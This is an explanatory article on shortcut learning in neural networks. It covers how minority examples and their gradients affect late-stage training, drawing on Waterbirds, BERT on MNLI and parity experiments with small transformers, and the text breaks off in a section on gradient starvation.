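# Minority examples and late-stage learning dynamics in neural networks

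## Majority examples, minority examples and the gradient once a shortcut is learned

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the known labels of a set of examples. In many datasets, two different rules would give nearly all of the labels, and networks often learn the simpler one, called a shortcut, first. The shortcut relies on an easily detected feature that usually accompanies the label, so it is right on most training examples but fails on those where the feature and the label don't match. The other rule, called the core rule, gives the right label on every example.

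Majority examples are the training examples that a shortcut labels correctly, and minority examples are those it labels incorrectly. Their fractions of the training set are the majority share r and the minority share λ = 1 − r. A network that follows the shortcut makes large errors on the minority examples, and researchers disagree about how those errors affect the rest of training. They may force the network to learn the core rule. The network may instead memorise the minority examples, fitting the details of each one without learning a rule that generalises to new cases. Or the later changes inside the network may have causes other than these errors.

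### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test case that is now standard. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other species "landbird". In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The core rule uses the bird to predict the label, while the shortcut uses the background. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists the two matching combinations of bird and background as majority groups and the two mismatched ones as minority groups, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of images in each.

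| Group | Role | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | majority | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | minority | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | minority | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | majority | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

The minority groups contain 240 of the 4,795 training images, so r is 0.95 and λ is 0.05. The backgrounds are evenly split in the validation and test sets, so there are enough mismatched images to measure accuracy on them.

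Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, that had been pretrained on other images and trained it for 300 epochs (passes through the training set). With ordinary settings, the network learned to classify every training image correctly, including the minority images. Its test accuracy averaged 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but was only 60.0% in the worst of the four groups. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) also ran ordinary training on Waterbirds and obtained 62.6% in the worst group.

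After one epoch, worst-group accuracy was only 7.1% on training images and 6.7% on test images, although the weighted test average was already 93.8%. These results are close to those of a network that uses only the background. Given the group counts, such a network would have a weighted average of 95.0% and fail on every minority image. A network that answers "landbird" to almost everything could also score poorly in one group, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, but its weighted average would be only 76.8%.

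Between the first epoch and the last, accuracy in the worst group rose by about 93 percentage points on training images and about 53 on test images. By the end, the network fit all of its minority training examples, but only part of what it learned from them carried over to new ones.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes a known labelling error in the dataset, where three species labelled "waterbird" should be landbirds. An image of one of these species on a land background counts as a minority example even though bird and background agree, and a network that could distinguish the two kinds of bird perfectly would still be marked wrong on it. A network can fit such an image only by learning the species as an exception or memorising the image. In a group of 56 training images, a handful of these cases can affect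 the results.

### Loss, margin, residual and saturation

The loss measures how badly the network does on an example. For classification it is usually −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives the correct label. This is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Training moves the weights a small step against the average gradient over many examples, so an example whose loss has a steep slope affects the step more than one whose loss has a shallow slope.

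With two labels, +1 and −1, the network needs only one output, f, whose sign is its prediction. The margin of an example with label y is m = y·f, which measures how strongly the output favours the correct label and is negative when the prediction is wrong. The network gives the correct label a probability of q = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The slope of this loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − q), where 1 − q is called the residual.

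By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one example is

gradient of the loss = −(residual) × (gradient of the margin).

An example's contribution to training therefore has two factors. The residual measures how much error remains, and the gradient of the margin measures how sensitive the output on that example is to each weight. The residual is 0.993 at a margin of −5, 0.5 at 0, and 0.007 at 5, where the example has almost no influence. When a group's loss is near zero, its residuals are too, and its gradient nearly vanishes, which is called saturation.

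*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) uses the same definitions of margin and groups, with a loss twice as large. It defines the majority group as the inputs whose label equals the shortcut feature, so a predictor that outputs that feature has an accuracy of 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. Accuracy near zero on minority examples therefore indicates a learned shortcut, whereas a network that had learned nothing would be right about half the time.

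Training often also includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero regardless of the examples. A common version, the L2 penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Weight decay continues to act when every example is saturated, and its strength can determine whether a network fits the minority examples at all. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the L2 penalty coefficient on Waterbirds from 0.0001 to 1.0, with a lower learning rate to keep training stable, ordinary training no longer fitted the smallest groups. Accuracy in the worst group was 35.7% on training images and 21.3% on test images, although the weighted average accuracy on test images was still 95.7%.

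### Circuits and attention heads

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone which computation produces an output, so many experiments on changes late in training look inside transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of items, such as words or numbers, in several layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the sequence and use weights to set how much each position counts.

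A circuit is the part of a network, such as a set of attention heads or neurons, that carries out one identifiable computation. Researchers usually find circuits by removing parts of the network and checking whether it still performs the task. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), for example, defines a sparse circuit as a subset of attention routes that suffices for most of the performance on a task. Its search kept about 28% of the possible connections between streams of information, and the reduced network still gave the exact answer on 93.4% of held-out cases.

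*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a circuit search can return circuits with different parts that implement the same function. If a search finds one set of heads early in training and another set later, the network may have changed its rule or moved the same rule elsewhere, or the search may have returned a different one of several equivalent circuits. Telling these cases apart requires testing what each circuit does on minority examples.

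### Evidence that networks learn the shortcut first

The one-epoch result on Waterbirds is direct evidence for one dataset. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) looked for the same order in language understanding in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on tasks such as MNLI, where the network must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "not" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so a network can do fairly well by using single words without comparing the sentences.

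Du and colleagues scored each MNLI training example by how much the network relied on shortcut words, and split the training set into a shortcut half and a hard half. They then trained on one half after the other, checking validation accuracy ten times within the first epoch. With the shortcut half first, accuracy rose quickly over the first five checks. When the hard half began, accuracy fell and validation loss increased. They infer that the network also learns the shortcut examples before the harder ones when the data is in the usual random order.

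This inference is weaker than it looks, because half of the score comes from comparing the network after one epoch with the fully trained network. An example gets a higher shortcut score if the network already bases its prediction on the same words after the first epoch, so high-scoring examples are partly selected for being learned early. Du and colleagues also kept the weights of the pretrained encoder fixed during the first epoch, so only the newly added classification layers changed then. The experiment does establish that examples with strong word cues are quick to learn, but it is weaker evidence about the order in which the whole network changes.

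Yang and colleagues provide a proof for a simplified setting. Each input is the sum of a core feature, a shortcut feature and random noise, and a two-layer network learns from a squared-error loss. At the start of training such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's share of the output grows in proportion to the number of steps. For the core feature of a class, the rate of growth is proportional to

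(number of examples in the class) × (strength of the core feature)².

For a shortcut feature it is proportional to

(examples in the class with the feature − examples in the other class with the feature) × (strength of the shortcut feature)².

The two contributions point towards the same label on majority examples, but on minority examples the shortcut feature pushes the output the other way, so the two groups' outputs diverge from the first steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the network's output alone is then enough to assign nearly all examples to the right group, provided that the majority groups exceed the minority groups by more than the noise.

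The formula also shows that imbalance alone does not make the shortcut grow faster than the core feature. In Waterbirds, the shortcut's count for waterbirds is 1,057 − 184 = 873, against 1,113 for the core feature. For landbirds it is 3,498 − 56 = 3,442, against 3,682. The shortcut's count can never exceed the core feature's, because the examples that have both the label and the shortcut feature are a subset of those that have the label. The shortcut therefore grows faster only if its feature is stronger in the input. In a second theorem, about the end of the linear phase, Yang and colleagues show that the output on majority examples depends almost entirely on the shortcut if the shortcut feature is much less noisy, relative to its strength, than the core feature.

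Experiments by Yang and colleagues on more realistic networks agree with the proof. On a set of handwritten digits in which colour matched the label in 99.5% of training examples, a small image network's output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch. On Waterbirds, they clustered the training images by the network's output at epoch 2, then trained while sampling more often from the smaller clusters. This raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6%, which would be very unlikely if the early outputs carried little information about the groups. However, they used validation images with known groups to choose the epoch.

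In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, Murali, Puli and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from medical and other image data. They find that a feature correlated with the label becomes a shortcut only if it is easier to learn than the core features, and that easy features appear in the network's early layers early in training. The claim that shortcuts come first is therefore best read as applying only when the shortcut is easier to learn. The proof of Yang and colleagues is also limited because it treats the core rule as a feature that a linear model can read. LaBonte and Muthukumar drop this assumption. Their core rule depends on a combination of two inputs, neither informative alone, and they still prove that the network learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate.

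### The balance of gradients at the shortcut

Suppose that a network has learned only the shortcut. It gives some probability p to the label that the shortcut indicates and 1 − p to the other label. On majority examples the correct label receives p, and on minority examples it receives 1 − p, so the average loss is

−r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p).

The slope of the average loss with respect to p is −r/p + (1 − r)/(1 − p), which is zero at p = r. The best predictor that uses only the shortcut therefore gives the shortcut's label a probability equal to the shortcut's reliability, r. At r = 0.9, that probability is 90% and the output has size ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Majority examples have a margin of 2.20 and a residual of 0.1, while minority examples have a margin of −2.20 and a residual of 0.9.

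An average minority example therefore has a residual nine times as large as an average majority example, but majority examples are nine times as common. Weighted by group size, the two groups' average residuals are equal: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the majority and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the minority.

What these equal pulls do depends on the direction in which the weights can move. Let s be the shortcut's answer and c the core rule's answer, each +1 or −1, and let the output be f = a·s + b·c. The core rule is always right, so the margin is a + b on majority examples and b − a on minority examples. A larger a raises the majority's margin and lowers the minority's. A larger b raises both. With a at its best value, ln(r/(1 − r)), and b at zero, the slopes of the average loss are:

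- along the shortcut (a): −r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 0, or −0.09 + 0.09 at r = 0.9
- along the core rule (b): −r(1 − r) − (1 − r)r = −2r(1 − r), or −0.09 − 0.09 = −0.18 at r = 0.9.

The majority and minority gradients cancel along the shortcut and add up along the core rule. Each group contributes half of the update towards the core rule, and the majority still contributes because it is not fully saturated. The same formulas give the values for other majority shares.

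| r | Size of margin | Residual, majority | Residual, minority | Weighted pull of each group | Total push towards core rule | Minority-to-majority residual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.420 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.180 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 99 |

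As r grows, the ratio between the residuals rises steeply, but the total push towards the core rule falls. Progress on the core rule can therefore be slower even when each minority example has a larger gradient.

In this model, a predictor that uses only the shortcut cannot keep its majority residual below 1 − r. If its margins grew to 6 at r = 0.9, the majority's weighted pull would drop to about 0.002 while the minority's would be close to 0.1, and the next steps would reduce the shortcut's weight until the margin was back near 2.20. The majority's loss can stay near zero only if the network fits the minority examples another way, either by learning the core rule or by memorising them.

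The model gives the core rule its own weight, b, which can grow from the start. This is a generous assumption, because in a real network several components may need to work together before the core rule affects the output at all. Parity (whether a sum or a count of ones is odd or even) is a standard test rule because no single input reveals it. Until the network has built part of such a rule, the slope in its direction can be close to zero, however large the residuals are.

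A more general statement needs no model of the shortcut. Let g_maj be the mean gradient over majority examples and g_min the mean gradient over minority examples. The average gradient over the training set is r·g_maj + (1 − r)·g_min. Where this average is zero,

g_min = −[r/(1 − r)] · g_maj.

The mean minority gradient is then r/(1 − r) times as large as the majority's and points in exactly the opposite direction. At r = 0.9, it is 9 times as large. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers on parity tasks with a built-in shortcut. They get the same 9:1 ratio from the number of examples in each group.

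The identity holds for any loss, any architecture and any division of the training set into two parts. It applies both to a network about to learn the core rule and to one that will keep using the shortcut throughout training, so a ratio near 9 alone cannot distinguish them. Weight decay changes the balance because the two group gradients must then offset its pull on the weights as well as each other. The ratio is not meaningful when the network fits every example, as on Waterbirds, because both gradients approach zero.

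### Three meanings of "late"

Research on this subject uses the word "late" for at least three different times.

"Late" can mean after the network has learned the shortcut. On Waterbirds, this covers nearly everything after the first of 300 epochs. The loss is then still well above zero, which leaves plenty of error to drive further change. At r = 0.9, the best predictor that uses only the shortcut has an average loss of 0.325, compared with 0.693 for guessing at even odds. Minority examples make up a tenth of the data but contribute about 71% of the shortcut-only predictor's loss.

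"Late-stage" can also mean after the training loss has come close to zero. The best-known example is grokking, in which generalisation appears long after a network has fitted its training set. By then the loss on minority examples is also close to zero, so their gradients are small and weight decay has more influence on the rest of training.

For large language models, "late" often refers to the last part of a long pretraining run. The loss never comes near zero, because text is not fully predictable. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows subject-verb agreement through such a run. The network learns agreement early, long before the circuit for it reorganises. Later, the main route for information about singular and plural shifts from an attention head in layer 15 to one in layer 13, the neurons that feed into and read from that route shift with it, and the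 number of subject neurons in the circuit falls. This is a late reorganisation because the circuits that produce the output change after the network already fits most of its training data.

### Five accounts of what happens next

The accounts below start from the same arithmetic and differ on what moves the network after it has learned the shortcut.

- Minority gradients drive a late reorganisation: once the majority is close to saturation, the errors on minority examples dominate training and lead a network with enough capacity to build a circuit for the core rule.
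- A learned shortcut suppresses or delays the core rule: by reducing the loss on most examples, it removes much of the gradient from which the core rule would have grown.
- The network memorises the minority examples: their loss goes to zero because the network fits them one by one, and accuracy on new minority examples stays low.
- Weight decay drives the late change: after the network has fitted its training set, the steady shrinking of the weights favours a general rule over a memorised solution that needs larger weights.
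- Skewed data makes the rule easier to find: an uneven training distribution gives gradient descent a usable signal about the core rule that balanced data would hide, and the errors on minority examples have no special role.

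## The view that minority gradients drive a late reorganisation

Chou and Hoang's parity experiments most directly support the view that errors on minority examples drive a network away from its shortcut. In their account, the majority's gradients shrink once the network has learned the shortcut, while the minority's gradients stay large and come to dominate training. If the network has enough layers and attention heads to hold a second computation, these gradients lead it to build a circuit for the core rule.

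This saturation hypothesis implies that a network should learn the core rule more often when the shortcut is right on 90% of the training examples than when the data are balanced, contrary to the usual advice to balance training data. When the shortcut is right on only half of the examples, the network can't become confident by relying on it, so the minority examples never come to dominate the gradient.

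"Saturation" is only roughly accurate, because the majority's gradient shrinks but doesn't vanish while the network uses only the shortcut. The hypothesis depends more on the ratio between the two groups' gradients. Chou and Hoang found that this ratio exceeded 9 to 1 in their two-layer networks at r = 0.9.

### Why hard examples dominate late in training

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a result with similar logic for linear models, which output a weighted sum of the input features. They assumed that a linear model can classify every training example correctly and that training uses plain gradient descent without weight decay. Once the margins are large, the residual of an example with margin m is close to e^(−m).

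They show that after t steps the weights have grown roughly in proportion to log t, and that their direction approaches a fixed limit. If the smallest margin in this limiting direction is scaled to 1, an example with that margin has an actual margin of about log t and contributes about 1/t to the gradient. An example with twice the margin contributes about 1/t². After 1,000 steps, these contributions are roughly one thousandth and one millionth, so the examples with the smallest margins determine almost all of the remaining training. The loss falls as 1/t, but the direction of the weights settles only at a rate of about 1/log t, so the model can keep changing long after its loss is tiny.

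Minority examples plausibly have the smallest margins. However, the theorem applies once the model already classifies every example correctly, whereas under the saturation hypothesis the model still misclassifies the minority examples when they begin to drive the change. The theorem also doesn't model layers or heads. It makes the dominance of hard examples plausible, but gives no reason to expect a new circuit.

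### An earlier result in BERT

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reported late learning from minority examples in a much larger network, BERT trained on MNLI. In MNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so word overlap is one shortcut. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply that the manager saw the tourists. Tu and colleagues counted 727 examples, among about 393,000 in the MNLI training set, in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second doesn't follow.

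Accuracy on ordinary validation data levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The training loss on minority examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Tu and colleagues then removed minority examples from the training set, starting with those with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell, and with 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models scored near chance. Removing the same number of random examples caused no comparable drop.

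BERT's performance on HANS therefore depends on the minority examples. This does not show that the size of their gradients matters, because removing an example removes both its gradient and its information about the core rule.

### The parity tasks

Chou and Hoang gave small transformers sequences of five integers from 0 to 19. The label is the parity of their sum, so the core rule has to use all five numbers. In the main task, the shortcut is the parity of the largest number.

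In the sequence 4, 17, 9, 2, 11, the sum is 43 and the largest number is 17. Both are odd, so the shortcut gives the right label and this is a majority example. If the last number is 12 instead, the sum is 44 and the label becomes "even". The largest number is still 17, so the shortcut still gives "odd", and the sequence is a minority example. The two rules agree exactly when the four numbers other than the largest have an even sum. That sum is 26 in the first sequence and 27 in the second.

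A second task uses the parity of the first number as the shortcut. The first number is 4 in both sequences, so the shortcut gives "even" for both. This is wrong for the first sequence and right for the second, so the two sequences swap groups.

Each training set has 16,384 examples, of which about 1,638 are minority examples at r = 0.9. If numbers can repeat, there are 3.2 million possible sequences, and the training set covers about half a percent of them. A network that only memorised the training set would then do poorly on new sequences. Chou and Hoang trained networks with one or two layers and one or two attention heads per layer, at majority shares of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They trained each combination for 15,000 epochs with each of 30 random seeds.

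They tested each network on two held-out sets, one with only majority examples and one with only minority examples. Accuracy near zero on the minority set again indicates that the network is using the shortcut, and accuracy near 50% indicates that it is guessing. A run counts as a success if it reaches 100% on the minority set at any point in training.

### Success rates at different majority shares

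The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30, with a weight decay of 0.1.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Largest number, r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | First number, r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 23 | 0 | 20 | 23 |

On the main task, networks with two layers and two heads succeeded in 0%, 43% and 77% of runs as the majority share rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The success rate of networks with one layer and one head fell from 33% to 7% to 0%. Both trends are too large to be due to chance. With 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 59% to 88% for a rate of 77%, and roughly 0% to 11% for a rate of 0%. At a majority share of 0.9, two-layer networks succeeded in 23 runs with two heads and 16 with one, but this difference is much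 less certain.

The result for two-layer networks was the same when the first number was the shortcut. They never succeeded on balanced data but succeeded in at least two-thirds of runs at r = 0.9. One-layer networks did best at r = 0.7 and rarely succeeded at r = 0.9. Some imbalance therefore helped them too, but at r = 0.9 the shortcut was strong enough that they mostly learned it instead.

### Accuracy on majority and minority examples over time

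At r = 0.9, every network had nearly perfect accuracy on held-out majority examples by the first epoch that Chou and Hoang logged, while accuracy on minority examples fell towards zero. In the networks with one layer and one head, minority accuracy never rose above 3% in any run.

In two-layer networks that succeeded, a second phase followed in which accuracy on minority examples rose to 100% while accuracy on majority examples stayed high, apart from brief dips in a few runs. Final majority accuracy averaged about 99% over all runs. The second phase began anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs into training, and the rise ranged from abrupt to gradual. Because the second phase started so late in some runs, a few runs that had failed by epoch 15,000 might have succeeded with more training.

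These curves show that the network does not learn both rules at the same pace. They are weaker evidence for saturation, because other mechanisms can produce the same shape. *Bias in Motion* (2024) derives the training path of a simplified classifier, which aligns almost perfectly first with the shortcut feature and later with the core rule. In that analysis, the order comes from two different timescales of learning, so a network could go through both phases simply because it learns one rule faster than the other.

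### Query-key and output-value circuits

To see what changes inside the network, Chou and Hoang separate each attention head into two parts, a division that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The query-key (QK) circuit determines how strongly one position in the sequence attends to another, based on the match between the first position's query and the second's key. The output-value (OV) circuit determines how a number affects the output once the head attends to it.

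For the largest-number shortcut, an attention head can use its QK circuit to find the largest number and its OV circuit to pass on that number's parity. The core rule depends on the parity of all five numbers, so the network can't attend to just one of them.

Chou and Hoang measured the QK circuit with a rank correlation, which compared the order of the attention scores with the order of the numbers by size. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical. In the sequence 4, 17, 9, 2, 11, that would mean 17 has the highest score, followed by 11, 9, 4 and 2.

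For the OV circuit, they found a direction in the network's internal values that separates even numbers from odd ones. They measured the correlation between each head's output along this direction and the true parity of each number. This correlation cannot exceed 0.867, because parity takes only two values and half of the numbers are tied at each value.

| Network | r | Outcome | QK correlation with size, peak | QK, end of training | OV parity correlation at QK peak | OV, later value |
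|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.5 | 10 of 30 succeed | 0.213 | 0.111 | 0.033 | −0.062 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.9 | stays on shortcut | 0.987 | 0.971 | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.5 | none succeed | 0.295 | 0.217 | 0.290 | 0.284 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.9 | core rule | 0.979 | 0.682 | 0.800 | 0.864 |

The later OV value is from the epoch of success for runs that succeeded, and from the end of training for the others.

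At r = 0.9, the shortcut circuit was about equally strong in the two-layer networks, which later escaped it, and the one-layer networks, which did not. In the two-layer networks, the correlation with size then fell from 0.979 to 0.682 and the parity correlation rose to 0.864, almost its ceiling. In the one-layer networks, the correlation with size barely changed and the parity correlation fell. Chou and Hoang conclude that the core-rule circuit displaces the shortcut circuit as it matures.

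The change in where the heads attend is better evidence of a change of rule than the parity measure is. The shortcut also requires the parity of a number, which may be why the parity correlation had already reached 0.800 when the shortcut was at its strongest. The measure can also miss a network that has learned the core rule. In one-layer, one-head networks at r = 0.5, a third of the runs succeeded, yet the average parity correlation was −0.062, with a standard deviation of 0.568.

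The attention weight on the largest number changed in the same direction. Chou and Hoang measured this weight from the final position, averaged over all heads. At the end of training at r = 0.9, it was 0.987 in networks with one layer and one head. In networks with two layers and two heads, it was 0.224 in successful runs and 0.623 in unsuccessful ones. A sum requires equal attention to all five numbers, or a weight of 0.2 each, so the successful networks were close to this. Chou and Hoang point out that this is an association, because they didn't force attention away from the largest number to see whether the network would then learn the core rule. The figures also come from a single test sequence for each group, though every network received the same sequences.

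Two-layer, two-head networks changed similarly on the task where the first number was the shortcut. Their weight on the first position peaked at an average of 0.671 during training and had fallen to 0.307 by the time they succeeded.

### When the first robust head forms

Correlations don't show what a head does, so Chou and Hoang also intervened on each head. They set its output to zero and measured the change in accuracy on majority and minority examples. They also copied its internal values from a majority example into a minority example, and the reverse, to see whether its contribution carried over. A head is "robust" if removing it lowers accuracy on both groups and copying works in both directions, with an average copying score above 0.5.

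| Network | r | Runs with a robust head | Mean epoch of the first one | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.9 | 0 of 30 | none | 0 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 0.9 | 9 of 30 | 7,567 | 1 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 0.9 | 27 of 30 | 3,226 | 16 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.9 | 30 of 30 | 960 | 23 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.5 | 23 of 30 | 4,291 | 0 |

At r = 0.9, two-layer networks formed a robust head about three times sooner on average with two heads per layer than with one. Chou and Hoang suggest that one head takes over the shortcut early, which leaves the minority's gradient concentrated on the other. The averages are only a rough guide because the timing varies so much between runs. For the two-head networks, the mean was 960 epochs and the standard deviation was 1,331.

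Forming a robust head is not enough for a network to learn the core rule. On balanced data, 23 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks formed one, but none learned the rule. This is some evidence against the explanation that balanced data fails because the conditions for reorganisation never arise, since part of the reorganisation seems to occur anyway.

Chou and Hoang also report that when a two-layer network first succeeds, 96–100% of its heads meet a looser version of the criterion that omits the minimum copying score. They interpret this as a threshold, with the network generalising once enough of its circuit has reorganised. But part of the pattern may follow from success itself, because once a network uses one computation for both groups, removing any important part of that computation will reduce accuracy on both.

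### Why capacity matters

Chou and Hoang attribute the effect of depth to competition for weights. In a one-layer network, the shortcut and the core rule need the same weights, and 90% of the training examples reinforce the shortcut. In a two-layer network, the first layer can keep the shortcut while the second encodes the core rule, so the minority's gradient can act on the second layer's weights.

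On this account, one-layer networks can represent the core rule but fail because they cannot hold both it and the shortcut. Results on balanced data support this reading. Ten one-layer, one-head networks reached 100% on that data, so the architecture can carry out the core rule when there is no strong shortcut. One run with one layer and two heads at r = 0.9 reached 99.95% on minority examples near epoch 2,400, then fell to 3%.

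In another experiment on the first-number task, Chou and Hoang zeroed the attention output of one-layer, one-head networks that had kept using the shortcut at r = 0.9. Accuracy on minority examples rose by 42 percentage points, from close to zero to roughly the level of guessing. The shortcut had depended on attention, and there was no sign that the networks had also learned a working core rule. The same intervention in successful two-layer, two-head networks reduced minority accuracy by 28 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30.

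Chou and Hoang are less confident that the capacity explanation holds beyond these tasks than they are about the rest of the account, because one-layer networks did better than two-layer ones on one of their tasks with three labels.

### Stronger weight decay and relapses

Chou and Hoang repeated the experiments with weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.4. On the main task, two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 1, 17 and 21 of 30 runs at r = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The effect of imbalance persisted, and the success rate at r = 0.9 fell only from 77% to 70%. One-layer, one-head networks no longer succeeded at any majority share.

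The 70% is misleading, however, because a run counts as a success if it reaches 100% even once. Of the 21 successful runs, 15 later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance, so only 6 of the 30 networks kept the core rule. Some runs at the lower weight decay also fell back.

These relapses are a problem for the simplest form of the saturation hypothesis. When a network returns to the shortcut, it gets the minority examples wrong again, so their gradients should grow again. If large minority gradients were sufficient, the network should then restore the core rule and keep it in place, but this did not happen in these 15 runs.

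Chou and Hoang call the relapses slingshot regressions. The term comes from *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), which documents repeated bursts of instability very late in training with adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. The comparison is loose because the original experiments used no explicit weight decay, and the bursts there often improved generalisation, whereas the instability in the parity networks undid it.

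### The failure on balanced data

The failure at r = 0.5 matters as much to the argument as the success at r = 0.9, but the saturation hypothesis explains it less well. Chou and Hoang attribute the failure to the lack of a strong shortcut circuit on balanced data, as indicated by the low QK correlation of 0.295. Neither group saturates, so neither gradient becomes dominant.

But a network with no useful rule still makes large errors. At r = 0.5, its residual is about 0.5 on every example, and in the simple model of the previous section the combined push towards the core rule is at its largest. When both groups push in the same direction, the minority does not need to dominate for the network to learn. This view therefore still has to explain why the network can't use this push on balanced data. One possibility is that the core rule has almost no slope at the start of training, and that learning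 the shortcut first, or training on skewed data, creates one.

Results from an easier variant with integers from 0 to 10 fit this possibility. Two-layer, two-head networks learned the core rule in all 10 runs with balanced data, and did the same at the other majority shares. Learning sum parity therefore does not always require imbalance, but imbalance helps when the core rule is too hard for the network to find otherwise. This variant also has only 161,051 possible sequences, so a training set of 16,384 would cover about a tenth of them, compared with half a percent in the main task.

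Strong imbalance still impaired the networks with one layer and one head here. They succeeded in 8 of 10 runs at r = 0.7 and only 1 at r = 0.9. The capacity needed seems to depend on how difficult the core rule is relative to the shortcut.

### Changing the weight of the examples that a shortcut misses

Chou and Hoang changed the number of minority examples, which alters both the gradients from those examples and the information in the training set. They did not test reweighting, which would give minority examples more influence without changing the data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*.

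They trained transformers to continue sequences in which a fixed rule determines each number from the previous three. In one example, the next number is the remainder when the sum of the last three is divided by 127. Such a sequence also follows a simpler rule, which is to double the last number and subtract the number four places before the one being predicted, again keeping only the remainder. This shortcut uses two numbers instead of three, but it cannot predict the fourth number of the sequence, which has only three numbers before it, although the full rule can.

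Other rules have shortcuts that miss more of the early positions, and the number missed affected what the networks learned.

- With up to three missed positions, the networks readily learned the shortcut but struggled to learn the full rule.
- With five or seven, they learned the shortcut first and the full rule later.
- With nine or thirteen, they tended to learn the full rule directly.

Chen and colleagues then tested two rules, one whose shortcut misses one position and one whose shortcut misses three, and multiplied the loss on the first prediction by 40. The shortcut phase disappeared, and accuracy at all positions was consistent with the full rule. However, learning was slower at later positions, where the shortcut would have been easier.

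This is good evidence that the weight of the examples a shortcut misses can determine which rule a network learns. It doesn't test late reorganisation, because the extra weight was present from the start and kept the network from adopting the shortcut. The shortcut is also never wrong where it applies, so a network can use the two rules at different positions without conflict.

Chen and colleagues' networks learned the full rule more readily when the shortcut missed more positions, but in the parity tasks, Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks learned the core rule more readily when the shortcut failed less often. The trends probably differ because the three-number rule can be learned without a shortcut phase, whereas the two-layer, two-head networks at the lower weight decay never learned the parity of five numbers from 0 to 19 on balanced data.

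## The view that a learned shortcut suppresses or delays the core rule

In Chou and Hoang's account, a shortcut eventually helps the network learn the core rule, because the shortcut's errors on minority examples drive that learning. Other researchers emphasise that once the shortcut fits the majority examples, their residuals shrink, and the core rule loses most of the gradient that those examples would have supplied. The minority examples then have to supply it, and there may be too few of them for the network to learn the core rule within a normal training run.

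### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. It analysed a small network and a class with two features. Every example in the class contains the common feature, and a fraction φ also contain the rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify the class.

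Let α and β be the network's weights on the common and the rare feature. Apart from a factor that both share, they grow at these rates:

- α: φ × (residual with both features) + (1 − φ) × (residual with the common feature only)
- β: φ × (residual with both features).

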